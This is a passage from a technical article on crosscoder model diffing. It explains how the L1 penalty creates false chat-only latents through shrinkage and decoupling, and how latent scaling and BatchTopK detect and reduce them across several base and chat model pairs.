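Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also reproduced the three peaks with simulated activations, which they built from a known set of shared and exclusive concepts. This confirms that exclusive concepts can produce peaks at the ends, but it doesn't rule out that shared concepts sometimes land there as well. The researchers left open whether the exclusive latents of real models reflect true differences in how the models process information.

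Testing whether a latent is really chat-only requires a measurement that doesn't rely on decoder norms. One has to take the latent's direction in the chat model and look for it in the base model's activations, on the tokens where the latent fires. Minder and colleagues did this and concluded that the clean three-way split was largely an artifact of the L1 loss.

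## How the L1 penalty makes shared concepts look chat-only

A base decoder vector of length zero can mean that the base model lacks a concept. Minder and colleagues identified two other possible causes, both of which follow from the form of the L1-penalized loss. In complete shrinkage, the concept is weaker in the base model than in the chat model, and the penalty removes it from the base reconstruction. In latent decoupling, the base reconstruction contains the concept, but other latents represent it.

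### Complete shrinkage

Take one latent in isolation and suppose that its concept has strength $b$ in the base model's activations wherever the latent fires. Let $u$ be the strength at which the crosscoder rebuilds it, which is the latent's activation times the length of its base decoder vector. The penalty on the base side is $\lambda$ times the same product, so the part of the loss that depends on $u$ is

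$$(b - u)^2 + \lambda u$$

The derivative is $-2(b - u) + \lambda$, which is zero at $u = b - \lambda/2$. A decoder vector can't have a negative length, so the best value is

$$u = \max(0,\; b - \lambda/2)$$

Below $\lambda/2$, the same threshold as before, the concept disappears. Above it, the penalty still takes $\lambda/2$ off the concept's strength.

Because the crosscoder's penalty adds the two decoder lengths, the same problem can be solved separately for the chat side, with its own strength and the same $\lambda$. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and a concept has strength 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. The crosscoder rebuilds it at 1.5 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. Rebuilding even 0.1 of the base model's 0.4 would cut the squared error from 0.16 to 0.09 but add 0.1 of penalty, raising the total from 0.16 to 0.19. The latent therefore gets a relative decoder norm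 of 1, the same score as a concept that the base model doesn't have.

The penalty subtracts the same amount from both strengths. When the strengths are unequal, this changes their ratio and therefore the score, whereas shrinking both by the same percentage would not. The table gives further illustrative cases with $\lambda = 1$, using Minder and colleagues' formula for the relative decoder norm.

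| True strength (chat, base) | Rebuilt strength (chat, base) | Score from true strengths | Score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2, 1.2 | 1.5, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 2, 0.8 | 1.5, 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2, 0.4 | 1.5, 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.6, 0.5 | 0.1, 0 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

A concept with a strength of 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model would reach the chat-only cut-off of 0.9 even without the penalty. With the penalty, a concept that is 40% as strong in the base model as in the chat model also reaches it. The penalty distorts faint concepts most. A concept with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 is almost equally present in the two models, but it still comes out as purely chat-only.

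The L1 penalty can also create a false base-only latent in the same way when a concept is stronger in the base model. However, Gemma's chat version has longer activations, which would leave the base side below the threshold more often. That may be one reason why Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder has 3,176 chat-only latents and 1,437 base-only ones, although tuning may also have added more concepts than it removed.

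The lost information is left in the base reconstruction error, the difference between the base model's activation and the crosscoder's reconstruction of it. In the first example, that error contains 0.4 units of the concept's direction every time the latent fires. If the base model lacked the concept, the error would contain none of it, so researchers can look there for signs of shrinkage. Such a latent represents an existing concept that tuning made five times as strong.

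The L1 penalty can keep a latent's base vector at zero if the concept is too weak in the base model. For the Gemma crosscoder, the threshold depends on the exact loss. The formula that Minder and colleagues print does not square the errors, and under that formula the threshold rises and falls with the total error on a token. A base vector grows from zero only if the latent's direction makes up more than $2\mu$ of the length of the base error, where $\mu$ is the penalty coefficient. They set $\mu$ to 0.041, which puts the threshold at 8.2%.

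The crosscoder explained about 84% of the variance, so the error is typically around 40% as long as the activation, where the activation's length is its distance from the average activation. The threshold is then about 3% of the activation's length. If 100 equally strong latents at right angles made up an activation, each would be 10% as long as the activation. On this rough estimate, a concept in the base model could be about a third as strong as a typical one and still vanish from the reconstruction.

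Shrinkage was a known problem in ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) before anyone trained a crosscoder. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) derives the same constant subtraction for an SAE on one model, and notes that features below the threshold would be "completely killed off". The post also tests for shrinkage in Pythia-70m, a very small open model. In five of its six layers, the SAE reconstructions were on average only 84% to 89% as long as the original activations. Retraining the decoders without the penalty, while keeping the encoders fixed, raised this to between 92% and 98%, which is good evidence that the penalty had caused most of the loss.

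The one-latent calculation only partly matches the details. Weak latents needed proportionally larger corrections than strong ones, as a constant subtraction predicts. But latents that fired often also needed larger corrections, and frequency makes no difference in the calculation. Real latents overlap and interfere with one another, so the formula explains why shrinkage happens better than it predicts how much a given latent will shrink.

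The same effect occurs in Lasso, a form of linear regression with an L1 penalty, which picks a short list of useful variables but underestimates their coefficients. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) add that the classical guarantees that Lasso will pick the right variables require the unused variables not to correlate too strongly with the used ones. The large dictionaries that researchers train on language models necessarily violate this condition.

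In an ordinary SAE, shrinkage mainly makes the reconstruction less accurate, and a user who only wants to know what a latent responds to can often ignore it. But anyone who sorts crosscoder latents by decoder length has to account for shrinkage, because it changes the lengths they are comparing.

### Latent decoupling

Now take a concept that is equally strong in both models, and leave shrinkage aside. The obvious way to store it is as one shared latent. Suppose that latent has an activation of 2 and two decoder vectors of length 1. Leaving out $\lambda$, its penalty is

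$$2 \times (1 + 1) = 4$$

The crosscoder could instead use two latents, each with an activation of 2 on exactly the same tokens. One has the chat decoder vector and a base vector of length zero, and the other has the base decoder vector and a chat vector of length zero. Their total penalty is

$$2 \times (0 + 1) + 2 \times (1 + 0) = 4$$

The reconstructions are also identical, because each model still receives 2 units of the same direction. The two solutions therefore have the same loss for any $\lambda$. If training settles on the pair, the dictionary will contain one latent that looks chat-only and one that looks base-only for a concept that tuning did not change.

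The tie occurs because the loss adds the decoder lengths. With a single norm over the stacked decoder vectors, the shared latent's penalty would be $2 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$, while the pair's would still be 4. Adding the lengths allows model-specific latents to form, but it also removes this advantage for shared ones.

A concept can be split in more ways when a crosscoder covers more models. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes crosscoders trained on four models at once and gives an L1 penalty that sums the decoder lengths across all four. A concept common to all four models could be one latent, four latents or anything in between, and all 15 possible groupings would receive the same penalty. The paper uses BatchTopK instead, partly because of the misleading latents that Minder and colleagues reported.

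For a concept that behaves identically in the two models, one would expect the crosscoder to learn a shared latent most of the time, even though the loss is the same for a pair of single-model latents. The pair takes up two entries in a limited dictionary where one would do, and latents in the Gemma crosscoders start out shared.

**When the texts only partly overlap.** Minder and colleagues also describe a richer case, in which this expectation fails. Suppose both models represent a concept with the same direction, but on different, overlapping sets of texts. Some texts bring it up in both models, some only in the chat model and some only in the base model. Ideally, the crosscoder would learn three latents:

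- a shared latent for the texts where both models have the concept
- a chat-only latent for the texts where only the chat model has it
- a base-only latent for the texts where only the base model has it

Two latents can do the same job. A chat-only latent fires wherever the chat model has the concept, including the overlap, and a base-only latent fires wherever the base model has it. With activations of 2 and decoder vectors of length 1 again, the penalties are:

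| Where the concept occurs | Penalty with three latents | Penalty with two latents |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model only | 2 (chat-only) | 2 (chat-only) |
| Both models | 4 (shared) | 2 + 2 (chat-only and base-only) |
| Base model only | 2 (base-only) | 2 (base-only) |
| Sum | 8 | 8 |

The reconstructions also match, so the loss is again the same, but this time the misleading solution uses one fewer dictionary entry.

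The two-latent solution is also easier for the encoder. In the three-latent solution, the shared latent has to stay off when only one model has the concept, and match the concept's strength when both do. A weighted sum followed by a ReLU can't do this exactly if the strength varies from text to text. The weights on the two models must add up to 1, with no bias, to match the strength when both have the concept, but neither weight can be positive if the latent is to stay off when only one does. In the two-latent solution, each latent reads the concept from one model.

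The two solutions differ in L0. On texts in the overlap, the three-latent version has one active latent and the two-latent version has two. The L1 penalty is the same for both, but BatchTopK directly limits the number of active latents, so it favors the three-latent version.

Under latent decoupling, the label "chat-only" is accurate on only some of the texts where the latent fires. On the rest, the base model also has the concept, but a base-only latent reconstructs it. The information is in the base reconstruction, whereas complete shrinkage leaves it in the base error. Several latents could also reconstruct the concept together on the base side, and the chat-only latent would be just as misleading.

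### Twin latents in the Gemma crosscoder

If decoupling happens in practice, some chat-only latents should have a base-only counterpart that points in the same direction. Minder and colleagues looked for such pairs in their L1 crosscoder by comparing the chat decoder vectors of the chat-only latents with the base decoder vectors of the base-only latents. They found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Random vectors would not produce matches this close, even across the roughly 4.6 million combinations searched.

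These twins are direct evidence of the problem, but they involve at most 3.4% of the chat-only latents and 7.6% of the base-only ones. The search would miss any concept that several base latents rebuild together. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the researchers found no close match between a chat-only latent and any latent scoring below 0.6. That crosscoder has only 134 chat-only latents, so the L1 crosscoder's rate would give about five pairs.

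A matching direction doesn't show whether two latents fire on the same text. To find out, Minder and colleagues defined an activation divergence score, which runs from 0 for twins that are always strongly active together to 1 for twins that never are. They calculated it as follows:

1. Multiply each latent's activation by the sum of its two decoder lengths, so that activations are comparable between latents.
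2. Find the highest value that either twin reaches on the training data, and call it $A$.
3. On held-out text, count the tokens where at least one twin is above $0.7A$.
4. Among those tokens, count the ones where the other twin is below $0.3A$.
5. Divide the second count by the first.

For example, suppose $A$ is 10. A token where the twins have values of 8 and 1 is included in both counts, and a token with values of 8 and 5 is included only in the first. If at least one twin is strongly active on 200 tokens, and the other is nearly silent on 150 of those, the divergence is 150/200, or 0.75.

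About 60% of the 109 pairs fire mainly in different contexts, and some of these almost never fire together. Other pairs overlap substantially. Minder and colleagues draw a different conclusion from each group.

Latent decoupling predicts that twins will often fire together. Both models represent the concept on the same texts, and a shared latent could have represented it there without increasing the L1 penalty. The split here comes from how the crosscoder was trained, so a researcher who attributed the chat-only twin to chat-tuning would be wrong about much of what it responds to.

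A latent has a single activation for both models, so even an ideal crosscoder would need two latents to represent twins that never fire together. These twins therefore can't be explained as one shared latent that training happened to split. Minder and colleagues interpret them as a sign that the models encode some concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts. On this reading, the chat-only twin reflects a change in when the model uses the concept, and its direction already existed in the base model.

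The 60% figure may overstate how often this happens, because the divergence score depends on activation strength as well as context. If one twin never exceeds 30% of the other's peak, every strong activation of the stronger twin counts as solitary. The pair would then score 1 even if both latents always fired on the same tokens.

Simulations by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues give the second reading some independent support. In their Claude crosscoders, the two models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts on both sides, such as text about chatbot behaviour. Simulated models with a fixed set of truly exclusive concepts did not reproduce this symmetry. Instead, the number of exclusive latents for each model followed the number of exclusive concepts the researchers had given it.

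They then simulated two models that drew on the same pool of concepts, with each concept having its own probability of occurring in both models at once. Concepts that rarely occurred in both at once came out as exclusive latents, in similar numbers for each model, even though neither model had a concept that the other lacked.

This would explain the puzzling base-only latents for conversations with an assistant in the first crosscoder experiments. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues give the example of a base model that has a concept for an assistant refusing a request. After tuning, the model might have a similar concept that also depends on the user's prompt, so the two concepts would occur on slightly different tokens. They call the simulation a "crude mock-up" and consider the symmetry only partly explained.

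Even if every base-only latent in the L1 crosscoder for Gemma had its own chat-only twin, 1,739 chat-only latents would be left without one. Each of those could be a case of complete shrinkage, a concept that several base latents reconstruct together, or something the base model lacks. Decoder lengths alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases.

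## Latent scaling and BatchTopK: detecting and preventing false chat-only latents

Decoder lengths are a property of the crosscoder, so a researcher has to look at the base model's activations to find out whether it has a concept. *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that does this, called latent scaling. It also describes BatchTopK, a change to the training rule that keeps most false latents from forming. The preprint is an early version of the Gemma paper that Minder and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025.

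### Fitting one direction to two models

A latent's contribution to the chat reconstruction is its activation multiplied by its chat decoder vector. Latent scaling finds the multiple of that contribution that best fits a set of target vectors, one per token. Write $y_i$ for the target on token $i$, and take it for now to be the activation of whichever model the researcher is testing. The best multiple, $\beta$, is the one that makes the total squared distance smallest:

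$$\beta_j = \underset{\beta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_i \lVert \beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i \rVert_2^2$$

This is a least-squares fit with one unknown. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

$$\beta_j = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,(d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot y_i)}{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert_2^2\, \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

The dot product in the numerator measures how far the target extends in the latent's direction. A program only has to keep two running sums per latent as it processes the text. For Gemma, Minder and colleagues used 50 million tokens of web and chat data, which took about six hours on one H100.

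They fit the latent once to the chat model and once to the base model, and divide:

$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the direction is as strong in the base model as in the chat model, and a ratio near 0 means it is nearly absent from the base model.

Suppose a latent fires on 100 tokens, always with activation 1, and its chat decoder vector has length 1. The chat model has the concept at strength 1 on all of them, so $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ is 100/100 = 1. If the base model has the concept at the same strength on 80 of those tokens, $\beta^{\text{base}}$ is 80/100 and $\nu$ is 0.8. If the base model has it on only 10, $\nu$ is 0.1. A crosscoder could give both latents a base decoder vector of length zero, even though most people would call the concept shared in the first case and mostly new in the second.

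$\nu$ would also be 0.8 if the base model had the concept on all 100 tokens at 80% strength, so the ratio mixes how often a concept occurs with how strong it is. It also gives more weight to tokens where the latent fires strongly. Suppose the activation is 2 on 10 of the tokens and 1 on the other 90, and the concept's strength in the chat model matches the activation on every token. If the base model has the concept only on the 10 strong tokens, $\nu$ is 40/130, or 0.31, even though those are a tenth of the tokens.

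Tokens where the latent is inactive add nothing to either sum. A concept that the base model represents only in other kinds of text therefore gets a ratio near 0, as would one that tuning had rotated to an orthogonal direction. A low $\nu$ is evidence that the base model lacks this direction on these tokens, but it doesn't establish that the model lacks the concept.

### The error ratio and the reconstruction ratio

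Computing $\nu$ with raw activations as the target can expose a false chat-only latent, but it can't show whether complete shrinkage or latent decoupling caused it. Complete shrinkage leaves the latent's concept in the base reconstruction error, while latent decoupling puts it in the base reconstruction. Minder and colleagues therefore fit each latent to the error and the reconstruction separately.

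**The error ratio**, $\nu^\varepsilon$, detects shrinkage. For each model, $\beta$ is fitted to what remains of the activation after subtracting the constant vector and the contributions of all the other latents. In the chat model, this remainder still contains the latent's own contribution, so $\beta$ should be about 1. In the base model, a chat-only latent contributes almost nothing, so the remainder is essentially the base error. Fitting $\beta$ to it amounts to using the chat decoder vector in place of the missing base vector and choosing the best length for it.

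In the earlier example, a concept has strength 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and an L1 crosscoder with $\lambda = 1$ reconstructs these as 1.5 and 0. If the chat decoder vector has length 1, the latent's activation is 1.5. The base fit gives 0.4/1.5 = 0.27 and the chat fit gives 2/1.5 = 1.33, so the error ratio is 0.2. This is the true ratio of the strengths, even though the latent's relative decoder norm is 1.

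**The reconstruction ratio**, $\nu^r$, detects decoupling. It is computed by fitting the latent to the crosscoder's whole reconstruction of each model. A chat-only latent adds almost nothing to the base reconstruction, so any signal the fit picks up there must come from another source, usually other latents. In the simplest case, a base-only latent fires on exactly the same tokens with the same direction and strength, and the ratio is 1.

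The ratios for some idealized cases, in which no other concept interferes, are:

| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The base model lacks the concept | 0 | 0 |
| Complete shrinkage, strengths 2 and 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Decoupling, twin fires on all the same tokens | 0 | 1 |
| Decoupling, twin fires on 30 of 100 tokens | 0 | 0.3 |
| An ordinary shared latent | 1 | 1 |

Neither ratio would be enough alone, because each is 0 in a case that the other one catches.

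Real reconstruction ratios are rarely 0, even for latents that seem specific to the chat model. Many of the dictionary's 73,728 directions partly overlap because they share only 2,304 dimensions, and related concepts tend to occur together. For example, a chat-only latent for dangerous requests might have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with a weapons concept that both models have. If both occur on the same tokens with a strength of 1, the weapons concept adds 0.3 in the chat-only latent's direction to each model's reconstruction. The total in that direction is then 0.3 for the base model and 1.3 for the chat model, so the reconstruction ratio is 0.3/1.3, or 0.23, even though the base model has no concept of a dangerous request. The constant vector can add a little in the same way.

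The error ratio is mostly unaffected by this problem because its target excludes the weapons latent's contribution. Minder and colleagues describe 15 interpretable latents from their BatchTopK crosscoder, and the measured values are consistent with this. The reconstruction ratios range from 0.06 to 0.43, while all the error ratios are between −0.10 and 0.03.

A chat-only latent counts as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The looser limit on the reconstruction ratio presumably allows for correlated concepts. The 0.2 limit parallels a relative decoder norm of 0.9, which also means that the base side is a fifth as strong as the chat side. Neither limit comes from theory, so Minder and colleagues also calculate both ratios for the shared latents to see what values concepts get when they clearly belong to both models.

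To check the ratios $\nu$, they also measured how much each scaled latent in the L1 crosscoder reduced the squared error in each model. The ratio of the two reductions correlated strongly with $\nu$. This check is fairly weak, because the reduction in a least-squares fit with one unknown is proportional to $\beta^2$, which largely guarantees the correlation.

### Testing the L1 crosscoders

Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B fail the test. About 18% have reconstruction ratios within the central 95% of the range for shared latents, and 3.5% are within the central 50%. On this measure, more than 500 latents classified as chat-only look like shared ones. Error ratios reach about 0.5, which means some concepts the crosscoder left out of the base reconstruction were half as strong in the base model as in the chat model.

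Chat-only latents that fire often tend to have higher error ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The BatchTopK crosscoder shows no such correlation.

Raising the cut-off on the relative decoder norm from 0.9 to, say, 0.95 would not fix the problem, because the L1 penalty distorts the latents' ranking as well as their scores. Minder and colleagues describe five interpretable chat-only latents from this crosscoder, and all five are in the bottom half of the 3,176 by decoder norm. One ranks 3,143rd, with a score of 0.903, yet it passes the test for chat-specificity, with an error ratio of 0.05 and a reconstruction ratio of 0.30. A cut-off of 0.95 would discard it and three of the others. It would keep the fifth, which is the only one that fails the test, with a reconstruction ratio of 0.59.

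To check whether these results came from a quirk of one training run, Minder and colleagues applied latent scaling to the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues released with *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. It is also an L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, but most of its training settings are different.

| | Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder | Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder |
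|---|---|---|
| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 265 |
| Within the central 95% of shared latents | 18% | 17.7% |
| Within the central 50% of shared latents | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Error ratios | up to about 0.5 | higher still |

The first percentages are almost identical, even though one crosscoder has twelve times as many chat-only latents as the other. Because Kissane and colleagues trained without Gemma's chat template, the false latents can't be a side effect of feeding template tokens to a base model. In both crosscoders, some of the chat-only latents are clearly distinct from the shared ones, so the L1 method finds some real differences but mixes them with many false ones. Both crosscoders were trained on Gemma with an L1 penalty, so the re-analysis can't separate the effect of the penalty from anything peculiar to Gemma.

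Latent scaling can serve as a filter for an L1 crosscoder, which is how an earlier workshop paper, *Latent Scaling Robustly Identifies Chat-Specific Latents in Crosscoders* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), presented it. The same test works on latents from ordinary SAEs. But a filter only removes latents, so it can't merge a pair of twins back into one shared latent or free the dictionary entries that the false latents took up. Doing either requires changing the training rule.

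### How BatchTopK selects latents

An L1 penalty keeps few latents active by increasing the training loss when latents activate. A TopK SAE instead sets the number of active latents directly, by keeping each token's $k$ largest latent activations and setting the rest to zero. This needs no penalty, but it forces every token to use the same number of latents, however simple or complicated the text is.

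*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxed this by selecting activations across a whole batch. For a batch of $n$ tokens, BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations, wherever they occur. With the paper's batches of 4,096 tokens and a $k$ of 32, it keeps the largest 131,072.

A small batch shows the difference. Take three tokens and a $k$ of 2, with these latent activations:

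| Token | Activations | Kept by TopK | Kept by BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 7, 5, 4 | 9, 7 | 9, 7, 5, 4 |
| B | 8, 1 | 8, 1 | 8 |
| C | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 3 |

Both rules keep six activations, but TopK drops a 5 and a 4 from token A while keeping a 1 and a 2 from the other tokens. BatchTopK keeps the six largest. Bussmann and colleagues found that their SAE used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. The tokens with very few latents were mostly the special ones that mark the beginning of a text, whose activations carry little information.

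On both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK gave better reconstructions than TopK at the same average L0. The comparison with JumpReLU, which also targets L0, was closer. On Gemma, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better at every sparsity level, but it degraded the model's predictions less than JumpReLU did only at the lowest $k$. JumpReLU is less practical because researchers can't set L0 directly and have to search for it, as they do with an L1 penalty.

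**Ranking in a crosscoder.** A crosscoder latent has two decoder vectors, so Minder and colleagues rank latents by activation times the sum of the two decoder lengths:

$$v_j(x) = f_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert_2 + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert_2\right)$$

The expression is the same one that the L1 penalty sums, but here it only determines which latents stay active. Those latents keep their full activations, and the training loss contains only the two reconstruction errors and a small auxiliary term.

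During training, whether a latent fires on a token depends on the other tokens in the batch, so the same sentence could activate different latents in different batches. To avoid this problem in analysis, researchers replace the batch-wide selection with a fixed threshold, $\theta$, after training. A latent then fires whenever $v_j(x)$ exceeds $\theta$. They estimate $\theta$ by averaging the smallest value kept in each of many training batches. In the batch above, that value is 3. If two more batches gave 2.5 and 3.5, $\theta$ would be 3.

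With a fixed threshold, the average L0 on new text stays close to $k$ but no longer equals it exactly. The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma had a $k$ of 100 and an L0 of 99.48 on held-out text.

**The auxiliary loss.** A latent that never makes the selection never affects the reconstruction, so training has no reason to change its weights, and it can stay dead for good. The usual remedy comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which treats a latent as dead if it has not fired for about 10 million tokens. It then works in three steps:

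1. Compute the reconstruction error that the active latents leave on a token.
2. Reconstruct that error using only dead latents, typically the 512 with the largest values.
3. Add the squared error of this second reconstruction to the training loss, with a small weight, typically 1/32.

Dead latents thus learn to represent what the live ones miss, until some are useful enough to be selected. This adds about 10% to the compute needed to train an SAE. A crosscoder has one such term for each model.

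The auxiliary loss was not always enough to prevent dead latents. For Llama 3.1 8B, Minder and colleagues also started with a $k$ of 1,000 and lowered it to 200 over the first 5,000 steps, an approach they recommend.

### Why the new rule produces fewer false latents

The L1 penalty shrinks decoder vectors because length costs something even where it improves the reconstruction. Under BatchTopK, that cost is gone. Once a latent is among those selected, its base decoder vector affects the loss only through the base reconstruction. For a concept with strength $b$ in the base model, rebuilt at strength $u$, the relevant part of the loss is now

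$$(b - u)^2$$

in place of $(b - u)^2 + \lambda u$. The best $u$ is $b$ itself, with no threshold below which the concept vanishes. A concept with strength 2 in the chat model and 0.8 in the base model gets a relative decoder norm of 0.80, where the L1 penalty would have raised it to the chat-only cut-off of 0.90. Lowering $\lambda$ in an L1 crosscoder would also reduce shrinkage, but it would let more latents fire. BatchTopK avoids this trade-off because $k$ alone sets the number.

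Faint concepts can still disappear, but they would be missing from both reconstructions. A latent for a concept with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 has a ranking value of 1.1, which is below the example's threshold of 3, so it would not fire. The crosscoder would miss a shared concept but would not label it chat-only.

As a side effect, decoder vectors no longer shrink all the way to zero. Jiralerspong and Bricken found that even the most one-sided latents in their standard BatchTopK crosscoder kept some decoder length in the other model. "Chat-only" is therefore a matter of degree under this rule, and the label depends more visibly on the cutoff the researcher chooses.

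**BatchTopK discourages decoupling.** When a concept is the same in both models, an L1 crosscoder can represent it with one shared latent or a pair of single-model twins, and the penalty is equal. BatchTopK instead ranks each latent by its activation times the summed lengths of its decoder vectors. Suppose the shared latent has an activation of 2 and two decoder vectors of length 1. Its ranking value is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. Each twin has the same activation but only one nonzero decoder vector, also of length 1, so its ranking value is 2. With a threshold of 3, the shared latent fires and neither twin does.

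If the concept is strong enough for the twins to fire as well, they take two places in the batch where the shared latent would take one. The extra place could have gone to another latent that reduced the error.

For the same reason, BatchTopK favors the three-latent solution when the two models have the concept on overlapping sets of texts, provided the dictionary has room for the extra latent. If the overlap is rare, that latent may be more useful for another concept, so some decoupling can remain.

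The combined ranking seems to matter. When Minder and colleagues tried a variant that selects latents separately for each model, it produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and no more chat-specific latents. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* suggests that TopK or JumpReLU would probably work about as well as BatchTopK, since both also target L0 directly. This is a guess, but a reasonable one given that shared mechanism.

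### Five pairs of models

On Gemma 2 2B, switching from the L1 penalty to BatchTopK cut the number of chat-only latents from 3,176 to 134 and base-only latents from 1,437 to 5. Shared latents rose from 53,569 to 62,373. The reconstruction ratios of the 134 chat-only latents do not overlap with the main range for shared latents, and their error ratios are almost all near 0. Two of the three peaks found in the first crosscoder experiments have nearly disappeared.

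Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four more model pairs. Two are base and chat versions of Meta's Llama models. The other two compare an already tuned model with a version trained further in a narrow domain. Meditron3-Gemma2-2B is Gemma's chat model after training on medical text. Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B is a small DeepSeek reasoning model trained further with a long period of reinforcement learning. For these two pairs, "tuned-only" in the table means a relative decoder norm of at least 0.9 in favor of the later model.

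| Pair | L1: tuned-only latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: tuned-only latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and Meditron3 | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Nemotron | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |

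"False" means a ratio above 0.6, which is a more lenient cutoff than the test for chat-specific latents uses. A latent with a reconstruction ratio of 0.55 fails that test but does not count as false in the table, so the share of L1 latents that fail the test must be at least as high as the percentages shown. Gemma's error ratios reach only about 0.5, so nearly all its false latents must have been counted as false because of their reconstruction ratio. Correlated concepts can also raise that ratio, so a few of the 2,132 may be genuine.

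The L1 crosscoder does worst on the pairs with narrow tuning. This is expected if the penalty creates false latents regardless of what the tuning changed, because narrow tuning adds few real differences and the false latents then make up a larger share of the total. The Nemotron pair is the clearest case, with 58 false latents out of 59.

The zeros for BatchTopK mean that no latent reached a relative decoder norm of 0.9, which doesn't show that the training changed nothing. In the Meditron3 crosscoder, 13 latents had a latent scaling ratio below 0.2, although none did in the Nemotron crosscoder. *Delta-Crosscoder* adopts BatchTopK because of the L1 artifacts, but reports that a standard crosscoder with this rule still misses the small changes that drive a narrowly tuned model's behavior. For narrow tuning, BatchTopK may therefore remove the false latents without finding any real ones.

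Llama's template tokens have very different embeddings (the vectors with which a model first represents its tokens) from Gemma's, so Minder and colleagues replaced several of them with ordinary tokens. They also used only 10 million tokens to fit the scales for the 8B model. Each entry in the table comes from one crosscoder, so the table doesn't show how much the percentages would vary between training runs. But the difference is in the same direction in all five pairs, and the smallest gap, for Llama 3.1 8B, is 49.5% against 13.4%.

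### Comparing equal numbers of latents

A low false rate does not by itself make BatchTopK the better tool. Of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, 1,044 are not false by the table's definition, compared with 133 in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Someone willing to run latent scaling on every chat-only latent might prefer the L1 crosscoder's longer list. BatchTopK's low rate could also simply reflect a stricter selection, since far fewer of its latents reach a score of 0.9.

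To rule this out, Minder and colleagues compared the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that had the highest relative decoder norms. Most of these BatchTopK latents score below 0.9. They then counted how many latents in each group had both ratios below a limit, using a range of limits. The BatchTopK group had far more at every limit they tried, so the result does not depend on the choice of 0.2 and 0.5.

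Another count in the same preprint covers more than the matched lists, since one of its totals is larger than 3,176.

| Limit on the ratio | Gemma, L1 | Gemma, BatchTopK | Llama 3.1 8B, L1 | Llama 3.1 8B, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | 301 | 234 | 382 |
| 0.4 | 201 | 979 | 765 | 1,263 |
| 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 | 1,594 | 2,073 |
| 0.8 | 2,970 | 3,269 | 2,440 | 2,848 |

For Gemma, BatchTopK's advantage is largest at the strictest limit, where it has 23 times as many latents as the L1 crosscoder. The advantage nearly disappears at 0.8, where most of the latents are present in both models. The gap is much smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, where BatchTopK has fewer than twice as many latents at 0.2. The L1 penalty evidently does more damage in some models than in others, and the damage is large in Gemma, which most of the published work relies on.

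The count also shows that a relative decoder norm cut-off of 0.9 is too strict for the BatchTopK crosscoder. Only 134 of its latents reach the cut-off, but 301 have a latent scaling ratio below 0.2. Some of the low-ratio latents that miss the cut-off may have a base decoder vector of moderate length that points in a different direction from the chat one. Latent scaling would detect this difference in direction, which the relative decoder norm ignores.

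In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the relative decoder norm correlates with both the error ratio (0.87) and the reconstruction ratio (0.73). Patching tests, which insert latents into the base model's activations, also support using the norm to rank latents in this crosscoder, but not in the L1 one. Researchers who train with BatchTopK can therefore use decoder norms to choose which latents to examine first, then use latent scaling to check the ones they want to make claims about.

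## What the chat-only latents respond to

Relative decoder norms and latent scaling identify latents that belong mostly to the chat model. To find out what those latents mean, researchers look at the text that makes each one fire. Minder and colleagues published descriptions of 15 of the 134 chat-only latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 15 concern the kind of reply a message calls for, such as a refusal, a summary or a correction, and few concern a subject such as chemistry or law.

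### How a latent gets its label

A trained crosscoder only numbers its latents, so people have to supply the names. Minder and colleagues did this in three steps:

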